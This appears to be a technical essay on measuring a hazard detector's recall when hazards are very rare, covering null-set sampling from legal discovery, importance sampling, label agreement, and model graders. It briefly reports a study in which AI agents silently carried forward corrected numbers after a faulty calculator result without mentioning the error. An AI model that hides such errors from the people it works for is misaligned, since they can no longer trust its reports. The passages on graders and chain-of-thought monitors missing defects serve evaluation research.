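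*Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) describes the target method, in which reviewers draw cases at random from the whole collection until they have found ten positives. They then set the threshold just low enough to flag all ten. This guarantees a recall of at least 70% with 95% probability. Recall can fall below 70% only if all ten come from the highest-scoring 70% of positives, and the chance of that is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%.

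In the worked example, finding ten hazards this way would take about 50,000 labels. About five times in six, the lowest-scoring of the ten would rank below the top 5,000 transcripts, so the team would get its guarantee but have more than 5,000 alerts to read.

### Discarded documents in American lawsuits

American lawyers have argued about these sample sizes in court. Each side in a lawsuit must hand over the relevant documents the other side requests, often from a collection of millions. Lawyers look for them with keyword searches or a trained model and set aside whatever the search doesn't return. They call the discarded documents the "null set" and the share of them that is relevant "elusion". Elusion corresponds to $h$, which is 0.008% in the alert-review situation.

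In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois considered whether a drug maker had to sample the null set, the documents its keyword search had discarded. The plaintiffs, who had sued over the price of the drug Acthar, had agreed to the keyword search but also wanted a random sample of the null set, with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. The drug maker objected to the cost but gave no evidence of it. The court reasoned that any search misses some relevant documents and that sampling the null set is a way to estimate how many. It found the sample reasonable and proportionate to the large amount of money at stake.

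A margin of error of ±2% at 95% confidence requires a random sample of about 2,400 documents. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), early work on legal search used samples of 2,399 to estimate elusion, which led to an "odd fixation" on that number. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says that vendors and commentators have greatly exaggerated how accurately samples measure recall, and that "±2% at 95%" is only a roundabout way to describe a random sample of 2,400.

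The complaint is fair, because the two-point margin applies to elusion, not recall. An elusion of 2% would mean about 20,000 missed hazards among the unflagged transcripts. The limit is much tighter if the sample contains no hazards, but finding none in 2,399 labelled transcripts would still be consistent with about 1,250 misses and a recall of 9%.

A similar problem arose in 2023 in the patent dispute *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*. Deal Genius had produced 54 emails from a set of searches. It then sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found two relevant ones, an elusion of 0.08%. Scaled up to the whole null set, that gives about 490 missed relevant documents, so the searches had found only about 10% of the total. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the 95% interval for that recall runs from about 3% to 47%.

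Favro, an expert the court had appointed as special master, ruled on the dispute in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*. He explained that when the null set is large and relevant documents are rare, the parties may need to keep searching even if the elusion rate is low. One extra search had already found 28 more documents, all relevant. He ordered Deal Genius to review the 50 documents that a second search had returned, and found that further elusion testing was warranted.

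Some protocols estimate recall directly. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the documentation for a widely used review program, recommends a test that samples from all documents and gives both recall and elusion, partly because regulators often ask for recall. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) gives the usual estimate of recall, which is the share of the relevant documents in the sample that the search had found. This works poorly for rare hazards. A random sample of 10,000 from the full million transcripts would contain two hazards on average, and about 13% of such samples would contain none. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from an association of legal search specialists, says that the burden of drawing a large enough sample is one reason elusion tests are replacing samples of the whole collection.

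Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, ordered a more careful design for reviews that use a trained model. The producing side divides its documents into three groups and samples each at random:

| Group | Documents sampled |
|---|---|
| Judged relevant by reviewers | 500 |
| Judged irrelevant by reviewers | 500 |
| Excluded by the model and never read | 2,000 |

A lawyer who knows the case then reads all 3,000 in one mixed set, without knowing which group each came from or what earlier reviewers decided. Let $N_1$, $N_2$ and $N_3$ be the sizes of the groups and $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ the numbers of relevant documents in the samples. The order estimates recall as

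$$\frac{N_1 r_1/500}{N_1 r_1/500 + N_2 r_2/500 + N_3 r_3/2000}$$

This is inverse-probability weighting, since each document in the third group had a $2000/N_3$ chance of being drawn. The second group contains any relevant documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected. A sample of unread documents alone can't reveal those errors, and ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that relying on such a sample can overestimate recall.

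Under Gilbert's order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the parties must also consider whether the missed documents contain anything new or important. If a search of a million documents finds 100,000 relevant ones and misses 18,000, the sample of 2,000 unread documents would contain about 40 misses, enough for a useful estimate. For the hazardous transcripts, one miss in the sample would represent 500 and give an estimated recall of 19%, while no misses would give an estimate of 100%.

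### Sampling by score band

A detector's scores show where its misses are most likely to be. In the worked example, 48 of the 80 missed hazards are among the 4,000 transcripts just below the default threshold. The other 32 are spread over the remaining 995,000. An evaluator can divide the unflagged transcripts into these two bands, sample each at its own rate, and weight each label by the rate for its band. Here are two ways to spend 10,000 labels:

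| | One random sample | Two bands |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in the next 4,000 by score | about 40 | 2,000 |
| Labels in the remaining 995,000 | about 9,960 | 8,000 |
| Hazards found, on average | 0.8 | 24.3 |
| Typical error in the estimated number of misses (true: 80) | 89 | 63 |

Labelling half of the upper band finds about 24 missed hazards, which implies about 48 in the whole band and makes a recall above about 78% implausible. A single random sample of the same size (10,000 labels) contains no missed hazards nearly half the time. Sampling by band reduces the typical error about as much as doubling the single sample to 20,000 labels would.

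The lower band is still mostly unread. The team has a 77% chance of finding no hazards among the 8,000 cases it labels there, in which case it estimates 48 misses and a recall of 71%. If it finds one hazard, that hazard represents about 124 misses, and the estimated recall drops to 41%. Even if it finds none, the lower band could still contain about 370 hazards. Adding the 48 in the upper band gives about 420 misses and a recall of 22%, which is lower than the 29% that would still be possible after a single sample with no hazards. Banding therefore makes the estimate more precise but doesn't improve the worst case, because it leaves fewer labels for the lower band, where many hazards could go unnoticed.

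Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, faced this problem with much smaller samples. They studied SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that scan computer logs for signs of an attack. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, for example to make the rule ignore a particular program's activity. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran wrote an automatic test that compares successive versions of a rule and flags revisions that narrow it in this way. The test flagged 1,642 of 8,234 revisions.

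To check the test, one of the two judged a sample of 120 revisions by hand without seeing the maintainers' explanations. In the flagged group, 48 of the 58 revisions that he could decide were real cases of narrowing, for a precision of 82.8%. The unflagged revisions fell into four groups:

| Unflagged revisions | Number | Judged | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the exclusions | 5,861 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
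| Exclusions rewritten, no net change | 354 | 9 | 3 | 118 |
| Exclusions removed | 304 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Wider coverage with an exclusion attached | 73 | 5 | 1 | 15 |

Scaling up the flagged sample gives about 1,359 true positives. With 133 estimated misses, recall is 91.1%, the figure in the paper's abstract.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the largest group, where 13 labelled revisions represent 5,861. Finding no misses among 13 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate as high as about 21%. That rate would add about 1,200 misses and lower recall to roughly 50%, even if every other estimate in the table were exact. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran give a separate interval for each of the four groups but no overall interval, which they say would imply more precision than the design supports.

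They also left out the revisions that the rater couldn't label, which made up 19 of the 54 sampled from the unflagged groups. If those included more misses than the ones he could label, recall would be lower still. After the labelling, they corrected the test and moved six of the sampled revisions between the flagged and unflagged groups. The final test was therefore based partly on the data used to evaluate it.

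### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each case its own chance of selection, instead of the same chance for every case in a band. A case's chance usually rises with its score, and its label is again weighted by the inverse of that chance.

It is easy to favour high scores too strongly. If case $i$ has probability $q_i$ of being positive, and the evaluator selects cases independently, the variance of the estimated number of positives, given how many there are, is on average

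$$\sum_i q_i\,\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

For a fixed number of labels, this is smallest when $p_i$ is proportional to the square root of $q_i$, as long as no $p_i$ reaches 1. In the worked example, a transcript in the upper band is about 370 times as likely to be hazardous as one in the lower band, so the best split labels the upper band at about 19 times the rate of the lower band. The split of 2,000 and 8,000 labels uses 62 times the rate. Moving to the best split would reduce the typical error only from 63 to 60, but favouring the upper band much more heavily would make the estimate worse.

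Rare, very large weights make the estimate unreliable. Suppose the evaluator gives each transcript in the lowest-scoring half a one in 10,000 chance of selection. If a selected one is hazardous, it counts as 10,000 misses, and the estimated recall falls to about 1%. Most samples contain no such case and slightly underestimate the misses, while a few greatly overestimate them. The estimated number of misses is correct on average over many audits, but a team usually runs only one.

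In practice nobody knows $q_i$, so researchers start from a model's estimate of it. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) builds on an earlier method that chooses cases in this way to estimate the F-measure, and notes that few methods suit very rare categories with very few labels. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) considers tasks with a million or more negatives for every positive, and updates each case's chance of selection as labels arrive. In experiments with fixed numbers of labels, this gave a lower average squared error than the best existing methods. The method can select more cases from regions where positives turn up, but it gains little information about a region where the first few hundred labels are all negative.

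### Pinterest's daily audit

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has used importance sampling every day for more than a year to estimate what share of the day's views went to content that broke a given policy (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Because the estimate is based on views, an image that a million people saw counts far more than one that ten people saw.

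For each item $j$, let $C_j$ be its number of views and $s_j$ the risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The system draws items with chances proportional to

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

The exponent $\nu$ sets how strongly the sample favours widely seen items, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly it favours high scores. In production both are 1. The small constant $\epsilon$ gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection, and items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. A language model then labels the sampled items, and the system weights each label by the inverse of the item's probability of selection. The risk score affects which items the model labels but is never used as a label.

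Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, sampling by views and score found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, to see what happens as $\gamma$ rises. The effective sample size in this table is the number of equally weighted labels that would be as informative, according to a standard approximation:

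| $\gamma$ | Effective sample size, from 10,000 labels | Width of the 95% interval, relative to $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1.85 |
| 1 | about 4,300 | 1 |
| 2 | about 800 | 0.85 |
| 4 | about 100 | 2.9 |

At $\gamma = 4$, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, compared with 1.9% at $\gamma = 1$. But the interval was almost three times as wide, because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest $\gamma$ that finds enough violations.

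They also made the simulated risk scores worse at separating violations from harmless items, as might happen when users start posting a new kind of content. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval became 63% wider in the most severe case. The effective sample size hardly changed, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem. Pinterest therefore also monitors how many violations each sample contains.

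This robustness depends on averaging over enough violations. The simulated rate of 0.5% is 25 times the prevalence in the worked example, and Pinterest keeps its real rates confidential. A new kind of hazard that the risk models score near zero would appear in the sample only occasionally, and each case would have a large weight.

The system measures violations that people saw, which are mostly those that Pinterest's other controls missed or caught late. To calculate a detector's recall, the company would also need to count the violations the detector caught. Across Pinterest's policies, measured prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a rise in reports may be weak evidence that the hazard has become more common.

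Dobi and colleagues report that the language model costs about 95% less per label than human review. Their example configurations use between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day for each policy. At those rates, the 125,000 labels needed to find ten missed transcripts would take between two days and two weeks. But with a hazard this rare, even a very small share of harmless transcripts wrongly labelled hazardous would far outnumber the ten real ones.

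## Expert consensus labels and model graders

A random audit is right on average only if the people reading the transcripts label them correctly. A reference label is the judgement an evaluator treats as truth, so any mistake in it carries over into the detector's score. A larger sample doesn't help, because the proportion of mistakes stays the same. Some evaluators therefore think label quality should come first.

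Suppose a careful reader judges the random sample of 10,000 unflagged transcripts, recognising 80% of hazards and wrongly marking 1% of harmless transcripts as hazardous. The sample contains 0.8 hazards on average, so the reader finds an average of 0.64 real hazards and about 100 false ones. Scaled up to all 999,000 unflagged transcripts, that gives about 10,050 estimated misses and a measured recall of 1.2% instead of 60%. For the real hazards to outnumber the false ones, the reader would have to wrongly mark fewer than one in about 15,600 harmless transcripts.

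### How several readers produce one label

Evaluators usually try to reduce such errors by asking several experts to read each case. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*, three radiologists read dental X-rays without seeing each other's answers or those of the AI model being tested. They then discussed the X-rays they disagreed on, and took a majority vote if they still disagreed. The study describes reliability testing as not applicable because the labels came from consensus, but comparing the radiologists' readings from before the discussion would have shown how often they disagreed.

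Evaluators can also send disagreements to an adjudicator. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) compared an automatic classifier's labels for AI agents' outputs with those of two annotators. On 15 of 98 items, the classifier and the annotators were not unanimous, and a third person decided without seeing any of the earlier labels. Because the classifier's labels helped determine which items went to the adjudicator, the paper does not claim that the final labels are independent of the classifier. The adjudicator would not have seen an item if the classifier and both annotators had made the same mistake on it.

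Some evaluators also accept more than one answer when experts disagree. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, asked clinicians to rate 112 invented psychiatric cases on a four-level scale of urgency, with five to eight ratings per case. They classed 62 cases as "clear" because at least 75% of the ratings agreed. Another 48 were "edge" cases, in which all ratings, or all but one, fell on two neighbouring levels, and either level counted as correct. The remaining two cases had no consensus label. The choice of label affected the main result. The chatbots underrated 5.5% of emergencies according to the urgency levels the researchers assigned when designing the cases, and 8.1% according to the clinicians' clear labels.

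### What a majority vote gains

Let each of three readers have recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, and let them make their mistakes independently. The majority marks a case as hazardous if all three readers do or if exactly two do, so

$$\text{majority recall} = r^3 + 3r^2(1-r), \qquad \text{majority false positive rate} = f^3 + 3f^2(1-f)$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $f = 0.01$, the majority has a recall of 89.6% and a false positive rate of 0.03%. The vote improves recall slightly and removes 97% of the false positives. These are the average results for the audit of 10,000 unflagged transcripts, assuming that staff have correctly identified the 120 flagged hazards:

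| Who decides the label | False hazards in the sample | Real hazards found | Estimated misses (true: 80) | Measured recall (true: 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 100 | 0.64 | 10,053 | 1.2% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 0.72 | 369 | 25% |
| Majority of five | 0.1 | 0.75 | 85 | 58% |
| One reader, with perfect re-reading of positives | 0 | 0.64 | 64 | 65% |

Three readers are still not enough, because the three false hazards outnumber the real ones by about four to one. Five independent readers would nearly solve the problem, but they would have to read 50,000 transcripts between them.

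The method in the last row requires much less reading. One reader reads all 10,000 transcripts, and a panel of experts re-reads only the 101 or so that the reader marked as hazardous. If the panel makes no mistakes, measured recall is 65%. This is a little too high because the panel never sees the fifth of hazards that the first reader missed, a limit that also applies to Transluce's second check of severe cases. The trade-off is worthwhile for a rare hazard, since the panel removes 100 false hazards while the method leaves out only 0.16 real ones on average.

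When reviewers re-read only the cases where an evaluator and a human label disagree, every label they reverse makes the evaluator look better. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested an automatic evaluator that decides whether a language model's response shows a successful jailbreak. Reviewers re-read all 84 responses on which the evaluator and the first human label disagreed, without knowing either verdict. They reversed the human label on 16 of the 74 apparent misses and 2 of the 10 apparent false alarms, which suggests that the first labels contained a good deal of error. But because they re-read only disagreements, any mistakes that the evaluator and the first labeller shared stayed in the results. Re-reading a random sample of the agreements as well would have shown how common such mistakes were.

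### Errors that readers share

The majority-vote formula assumes that readers make mistakes independently, but they might all mark a short story about a bomb plot as hazardous. Suppose that one in ten of each reader's false positives is a transcript that every reader gets wrong. Each reader still has a false positive rate of 1%, but the majority now marks about 12 harmless transcripts in the sample as hazardous instead of three, and measured recall falls from 25% to 8%. Ten of those 12 errors would remain no matter how many similar readers joined the panel.

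Experts can also differ systematically. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the rating scales. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.40 is a common minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Their average ratings differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described different approaches to treatment. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture.

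Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging more ratings would not solve this. A larger panel would give a steadier average, but that average would still depend on how many members favoured each approach. But the psychiatrists were judging the quality of responses, which leaves more room for differences of approach than deciding whether a user is suicidal. The study's result is therefore weak evidence about labels for a detector of suicidal intent.

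The choice of panel can matter for safety labels too. In *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) compared the labels that trust-and-safety experts and a large, diverse group of crowd workers gave to 350 chatbot conversations. They treat the differences as a matter of expertise, because the experts know the company's policies while the crowd workers may recognise harms from their own lives. An evaluator has good reason to prefer the experts when testing whether a detector enforces a written policy, but would also need the crowd to test whether it catches what users find harmful.

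### Cohen's kappa and rare hazards

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases to which two readers give the same label. This share can be high by chance, since two people who almost always answer "harmless" will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each reader assigned labels at random, keeping their own proportions. If the readers mark shares $a_1$ and $a_2$ of cases as hazardous, then $p_e = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

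Kappa can be low even when raters agree on nearly everything. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) compared a language model's labels for emotions in online posts with those of human raters. For 90% of posts, the model and one rater agreed on whether the author expressed sadness. But 96% of the posts did express sadness, so the agreement expected by chance was 86.5%, and kappa was only (0.90 − 0.865)/(1 − 0.865), or 0.26. This effect, known as the prevalence paradox, also occurs when nearly every label is negative.

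Two of the readers from the worked example, with unchanged skill, would get these results on three sets of transcripts:

| Transcripts | Prevalence | Agreement | Kappa | Chance that the second reader confirms a positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, half hazardous | 50% | 83% | 0.65 | 79% |
| Flagged | 12% | 94% | 0.70 | 73% |
| Unflagged | 0.008% | 98% | 0.005 | 1.5% |

The readers agree most often on the unflagged transcripts, where kappa is close to zero. This low kappa is a useful warning, although people often treat such values as a statistical artefact. When one reader marks an unflagged transcript as hazardous, the other agrees only 1.5% of the time, because nearly all the positives are mistakes. This problem could not be detected from a kappa of 0.65 measured on a balanced test set.

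Some researchers replace kappa with a measure that prevalence affects less. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) reports Gwet's AC1, which uses kappa's formula but sets expected agreement at $2a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the average share of positive labels. AC1 would be 0.98 for the two readers' unflagged transcripts, which hides the problem with their positive labels. The same paper includes a more informative check, in which three annotators judged arguments with eight known fallacies planted among them and caught seven, seven and six. Planting known hazards in an audit would likewise measure the readers' recall, though only for hazards like the planted ones.

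Kappa is also unreliable when it depends on only a few positives. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a study of safety rules for mental-health chatbots, two raters labelled 19 items in a pilot. One kappa depended on a single positive item and another on three, and the paper marks both as fragile. The paper also recalculated its conclusions using the second rater's labels. No conclusion changed direction, although one miss rate moved by 9.8 percentage points. Such a recalculation shows better than kappa whether disagreement between raters affects the conclusions.

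### Agreement depends on the question

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI cautions that these estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. It did not publish the precision or recall of the system behind them. A false positive rate of 0.05% per user would account for about five-sevenths of the 0.07%.

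OpenAI also reported that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, which it describes as fair reliability. This does not show how reliably clinicians can tell whether a conversation contains signs of distress. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how common undesirable responses were. Agreement of 71% to 77% would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if each clinician judged half the responses undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if each judged a fifth undesirable.

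The company's test results need similar care. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models grade these tests, and OpenAI deliberately chose cases that earlier models had handled poorly. On difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, an update to GPT-5 reduced the share of responses that fell short from 73% to 8%. That is a fall of about 90%, whereas OpenAI put the reduction in real traffic at 65%. The reductions for emotional reliance on the chatbot were 94% in tests and 80% in traffic, and those for suicide and self-harm were 61% and 65%. Hard cases are useful for comparing two versions of a model, but OpenAI warns that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic. Similarly, a detector's recall on hard cases would not represent its recall on traffic.

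An audit of AI agents shows how much a definition can change measured recall. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong number. An automatic detector looked for "quiet replacement", where the agent carried on with the right number without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. Two annotators then judged 60 of these calculator errors without seeing the detector's results. Half came from the 1,020 errors the detector had flagged and half from 2,148 it had not.

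The first annotator could decide 23 of the flagged events and confirmed 20 of them (87%). The same annotator could decide 24 of the unflagged events, and 10 of those looked like quiet replacements. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 887 replacements caught and 895 missed, for a recall of 50%. But in eight of the 10 misses, the agent had repeated the identical calculation, which the written definition excludes. Without those eight, the estimated recall rises to 83%. The second annotator had labelled all eight as negative, and that annotator's labels gave an estimated recall of 71%.

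The annotators agreed on whether an event was a quiet replacement in only 24 of 42 cases, with a kappa of 0.17. They agreed on which number the agent had carried forward in 32 of 35 cases. So they could mostly follow what had happened but had difficulty applying the definition. Even the 83% estimate is rough, because the sample contains so few unflagged events that each extra miss changes it considerably.

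Adeniji and colleagues also tested a detector for whether an agent had checked its work. Its labels matched a human reviewer's on 67 of 81 traces (83%). But the reviewer had found such checks in only six traces, so a detector that always returned "no" would have matched on 75 (93%). Of the 14 disagreements, 12 were false alarms and two were misses, so recall was four in six and precision was four in 16. Kappa was 0.29. The reviewer could see the automatic labels and, for 67 of the 90 traces reviewed in all, confirmed all of a trace's labels in one step, which probably raised agreement.

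### Dropping disputed cases

Evaluators often leave out cases when experts disagree about them. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* excluded scans if its radiologists could not reach a confident consensus, to keep the reference standard sound. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* dropped images if the two reference readers disagreed, because no valid label could be assigned. This has some merit, since a detector shouldn't lose points for contradicting a label that might be wrong.

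Cases that divide experts tend to be difficult for detectors too. If experts disagree about 50 of 200 hazardous transcripts, and the detector catches 15 of those 50 and 105 of the other 150, leaving out the disputed transcripts raises measured recall from 60% to 70%.

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained a classifier to sort social-media posts into hate speech, offensive speech and normal speech, using the majority label of three annotators. The annotators were unanimous on about half of the 1,892 posts in the test set. The classifier was right on 80% of the unanimous posts, 58% of the disputed ones and 69% overall. Dropping the disputed posts from the test set would raise its measured accuracy by 11 points.

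Some of the gap may come from wrong majority labels, but misreading is unlikely to explain most of it. The annotators marked the words that led to their decision, and among pairs who split between "hate speech" and "offensive" on the same post, 58% had marked largely the same words. These pairs seem to have noticed the same things but disagreed about where offensive language becomes hate speech, as moderators and users also do when a detector is in use.

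An average error rate can likewise hide a safety problem among negative cases that experts disputed. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, studied software that watches gallbladder operations and confirms whether the surgeon can see the anatomy clearly enough to place the first clip. Three experts rated each video. The usual method sets a threshold so that, on average, the software wrongly confirms 10% of the videos that the majority judged insufficient. On the test videos, it wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 (21%) that only one expert had judged sufficient.

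In the training data, 27% of insufficient videos were disputed in this way. With that share, an average false confirmation rate of exactly 10% would mean a rate of about 6% on the undisputed videos, which is what an evaluator who dropped the disputed ones would report. Xiang and colleagues explain the lower rate on undisputed videos with a proof that assumes the three raters are a random draw from a larger pool of experts. Among all rules with the same average false confirmation rate, the one that best predicts the experts' judgement also confirms the most disputed videos. A stricter threshold reduced the 8 false confirmations to 2, but it also lowered the share of sufficient videos confirmed on time from 35% to 10%.

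Evaluators can keep disputed cases without assigning each one a single true label. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses a data set in which each record of an AI agent's actions has two human labels, one under strict rules and one under lenient rules. With such labels, an evaluator can report recall under each set of rules to show readers how much the result depends on borderline cases.

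### Model graders that label everything

Evaluators increasingly use language models as graders because they can label far more cases than any expert panel. A grader could label all 999,000 unflagged transcripts in the set of a million. Its labels would still contain errors, and agreement between graders is poor evidence that they are right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared model judges across 100 kinds of harmful behaviour and found no consistent link between how often they agreed and how often they were correct.

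*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used the majority vote of three OpenAI models to judge other models' analyses of software vulnerabilities. The graders saw the code, the analysis and the reference answer. They labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect and called most of the rest partially correct. Kappa between the graders and human labels was 0.16 to 0.29, compared with 0.56 between two human experts on one model's analyses. In one case the graders unanimously accepted an analysis that rested on a basic misunderstanding of how the code worked. The test set deliberately included many cases on which the graders were likely to fail, so these figures overstate how often the graders would err on ordinary cases.

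A grader can also have high overall agreement with expert labels and still miss every case of the rare class. In a pilot described in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a model judge matched the author's safety-risk label on 72% of rows, but on none of the 11 rows labelled risky. Always answering "no risk" would have matched on 80%. Comparing a grader with human annotators is also unreliable when the humans hardly agree with each other. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can stand in for a human annotator. In its simulations, a grader giving random answers could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so the paper recommends using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

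### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If an evaluator knows how often a grader errs, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can correct its count. Let $h$ be the share of unflagged cases that are truly positive, $R_g$ the grader's recall and $F_g$ its false positive rate. The share $g$ that the grader marks as positive consists of the positives it recognises and the negatives it gets wrong:

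$$g = R_g h + F_g(1-h)$$

Solving for $h$ gives

$$h = \frac{g - F_g}{R_g - F_g}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula in terms of the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which it assumes are the same on the new cases as on the cases used to measure them.

Give the grader the same skill as one of the human readers, with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It marks 10,053 of the 999,000 unflagged transcripts as hazardous, of which 64 really are. With the exact rates, the formula recovers the true 80 misses. In practice the evaluator has to estimate the false positive rate from cases that experts have judged. Suppose they judge 1,000 harmless transcripts:

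| Grader's false positives among 1,000 harmless transcripts | Estimated misses (true: 80) | Estimated recall (true: 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,343 | 8% |
| 10 | 80 | 60% |
| 11 | −1,186 | Impossible |

A difference of one false positive is enough to make the estimate useless, and chance alone usually changes the count by about three. Reducing the typical error to 40 misses would require nearly ten million expert labels, ten times the size of the pool.

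Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often language models recommend products that don't exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the evaluation had only three human labels of the class needed to measure specificity, and three of that catalogue's four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the estimate to zero whenever the grader marks fewer cases than its false positive rate alone would produce, but a reader could mistake that zero for evidence that there are no positives.

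When a grader misses many defects, correcting its reported rate can give a very imprecise estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model judge with a recall of about 20% in a working system of AI agents. When such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the correction formula puts the true rate between 29% and 56%, depending on the error rates assumed. On one set of conversations the judge reported no defects at all, so the correction could not give a useful estimate.

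The Rogan–Gladen correction is therefore most useful when the problem is common and the grader's error rates are known. For a rare hazard, the evaluator would do better to have people re-read the cases that the grader marks as positive.

### Combining many model labels with a few expert ones

Prediction-powered inference uses the expert sample to correct the grader directly, without estimating its recall and false positive rate separately. Experts judge a random sample of the cases, and the grader labels all of them. Let $\bar{y}$ be the share of the sample that the experts mark as positive, $g_s$ the share of the same sample that the grader marks as positive, and $g$ the grader's share over all cases. The version in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), called PPI++, can be written as

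$$\text{estimated } h = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(g - g_s)$$

Because the sample is random, $g$ and $g_s$ are equal on average. So if the experts are right, the estimate is right on average for any fixed $\lambda$, however bad the grader is. If the sample happens to contain too few cases that the grader marks as positive, the second term raises the estimate. Setting $\lambda$ to zero ignores the grader, and setting it to one gives the original form of the method, which adds the average difference between expert and grader in the sample to the share of all cases that the grader marks as positive.

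The best $\lambda$ reduces the variance by the square of the correlation between the expert's and the grader's labels. For a rare hazard, the covariance of the labels is about $hR_g$ and their variances are about $h$ and $g$, so

$$\text{share of variance removed} \approx \frac{(hR_g)^2}{h\,g} = R_g \times \frac{hR_g}{g}$$

The last fraction is the grader's precision, so the gain is roughly its recall times its precision. A grader with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 0.64% on the unflagged transcripts, so it removes only 0.5% of the variance. Setting $\lambda$ to one with this grader would make the typical error about 11 times larger than with expert labels alone.

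A grader with the same recall but a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would help much more. Its precision would be 86%, and it would remove about 69% of the variance. With 10,000 expert labels, the typical error would fall from 89 misses to about 50, roughly the same improvement as tripling the number of labels. But most samples of that size would still contain no more than one hazard, so the evaluator would struggle to choose the best $\lambda$ or calculate a reliable confidence interval.

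### Graders with the detector's blind spots

A grader can be accurate overall and still give the wrong recall if its misses depend on whether the detector caught the hazard. Suppose the detector flags 120 of 200 hazardous transcripts, so its true recall is 60%. The grader makes no false positives and recognises 150 of the 200. If it misses the same share of flagged and unflagged hazards, it recognises 90 of the 120 flagged ones and 60 of the 80 unflagged ones. Measured recall is then 90/150, which is also 60%.

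Now suppose the grader misses the same kinds of hazard as the detector, perhaps because both come from the same family of language models. It recognises all 120 flagged hazards but only 30 of the 80 that the detector missed. It still recognises 150 in total, but measured recall is now 120/150, or 80%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction does not fix this if the evaluator applies the grader's overall recall of 75% to both groups. Dividing by 0.75 turns the 150 recognised hazards into the correct total of 200. It also turns 120 flagged hazards into 160 and 30 unflagged ones into 40, so the detector's corrected recall is still 80%. The evaluator would need to know the grader's recall separately for flagged and unflagged hazards.

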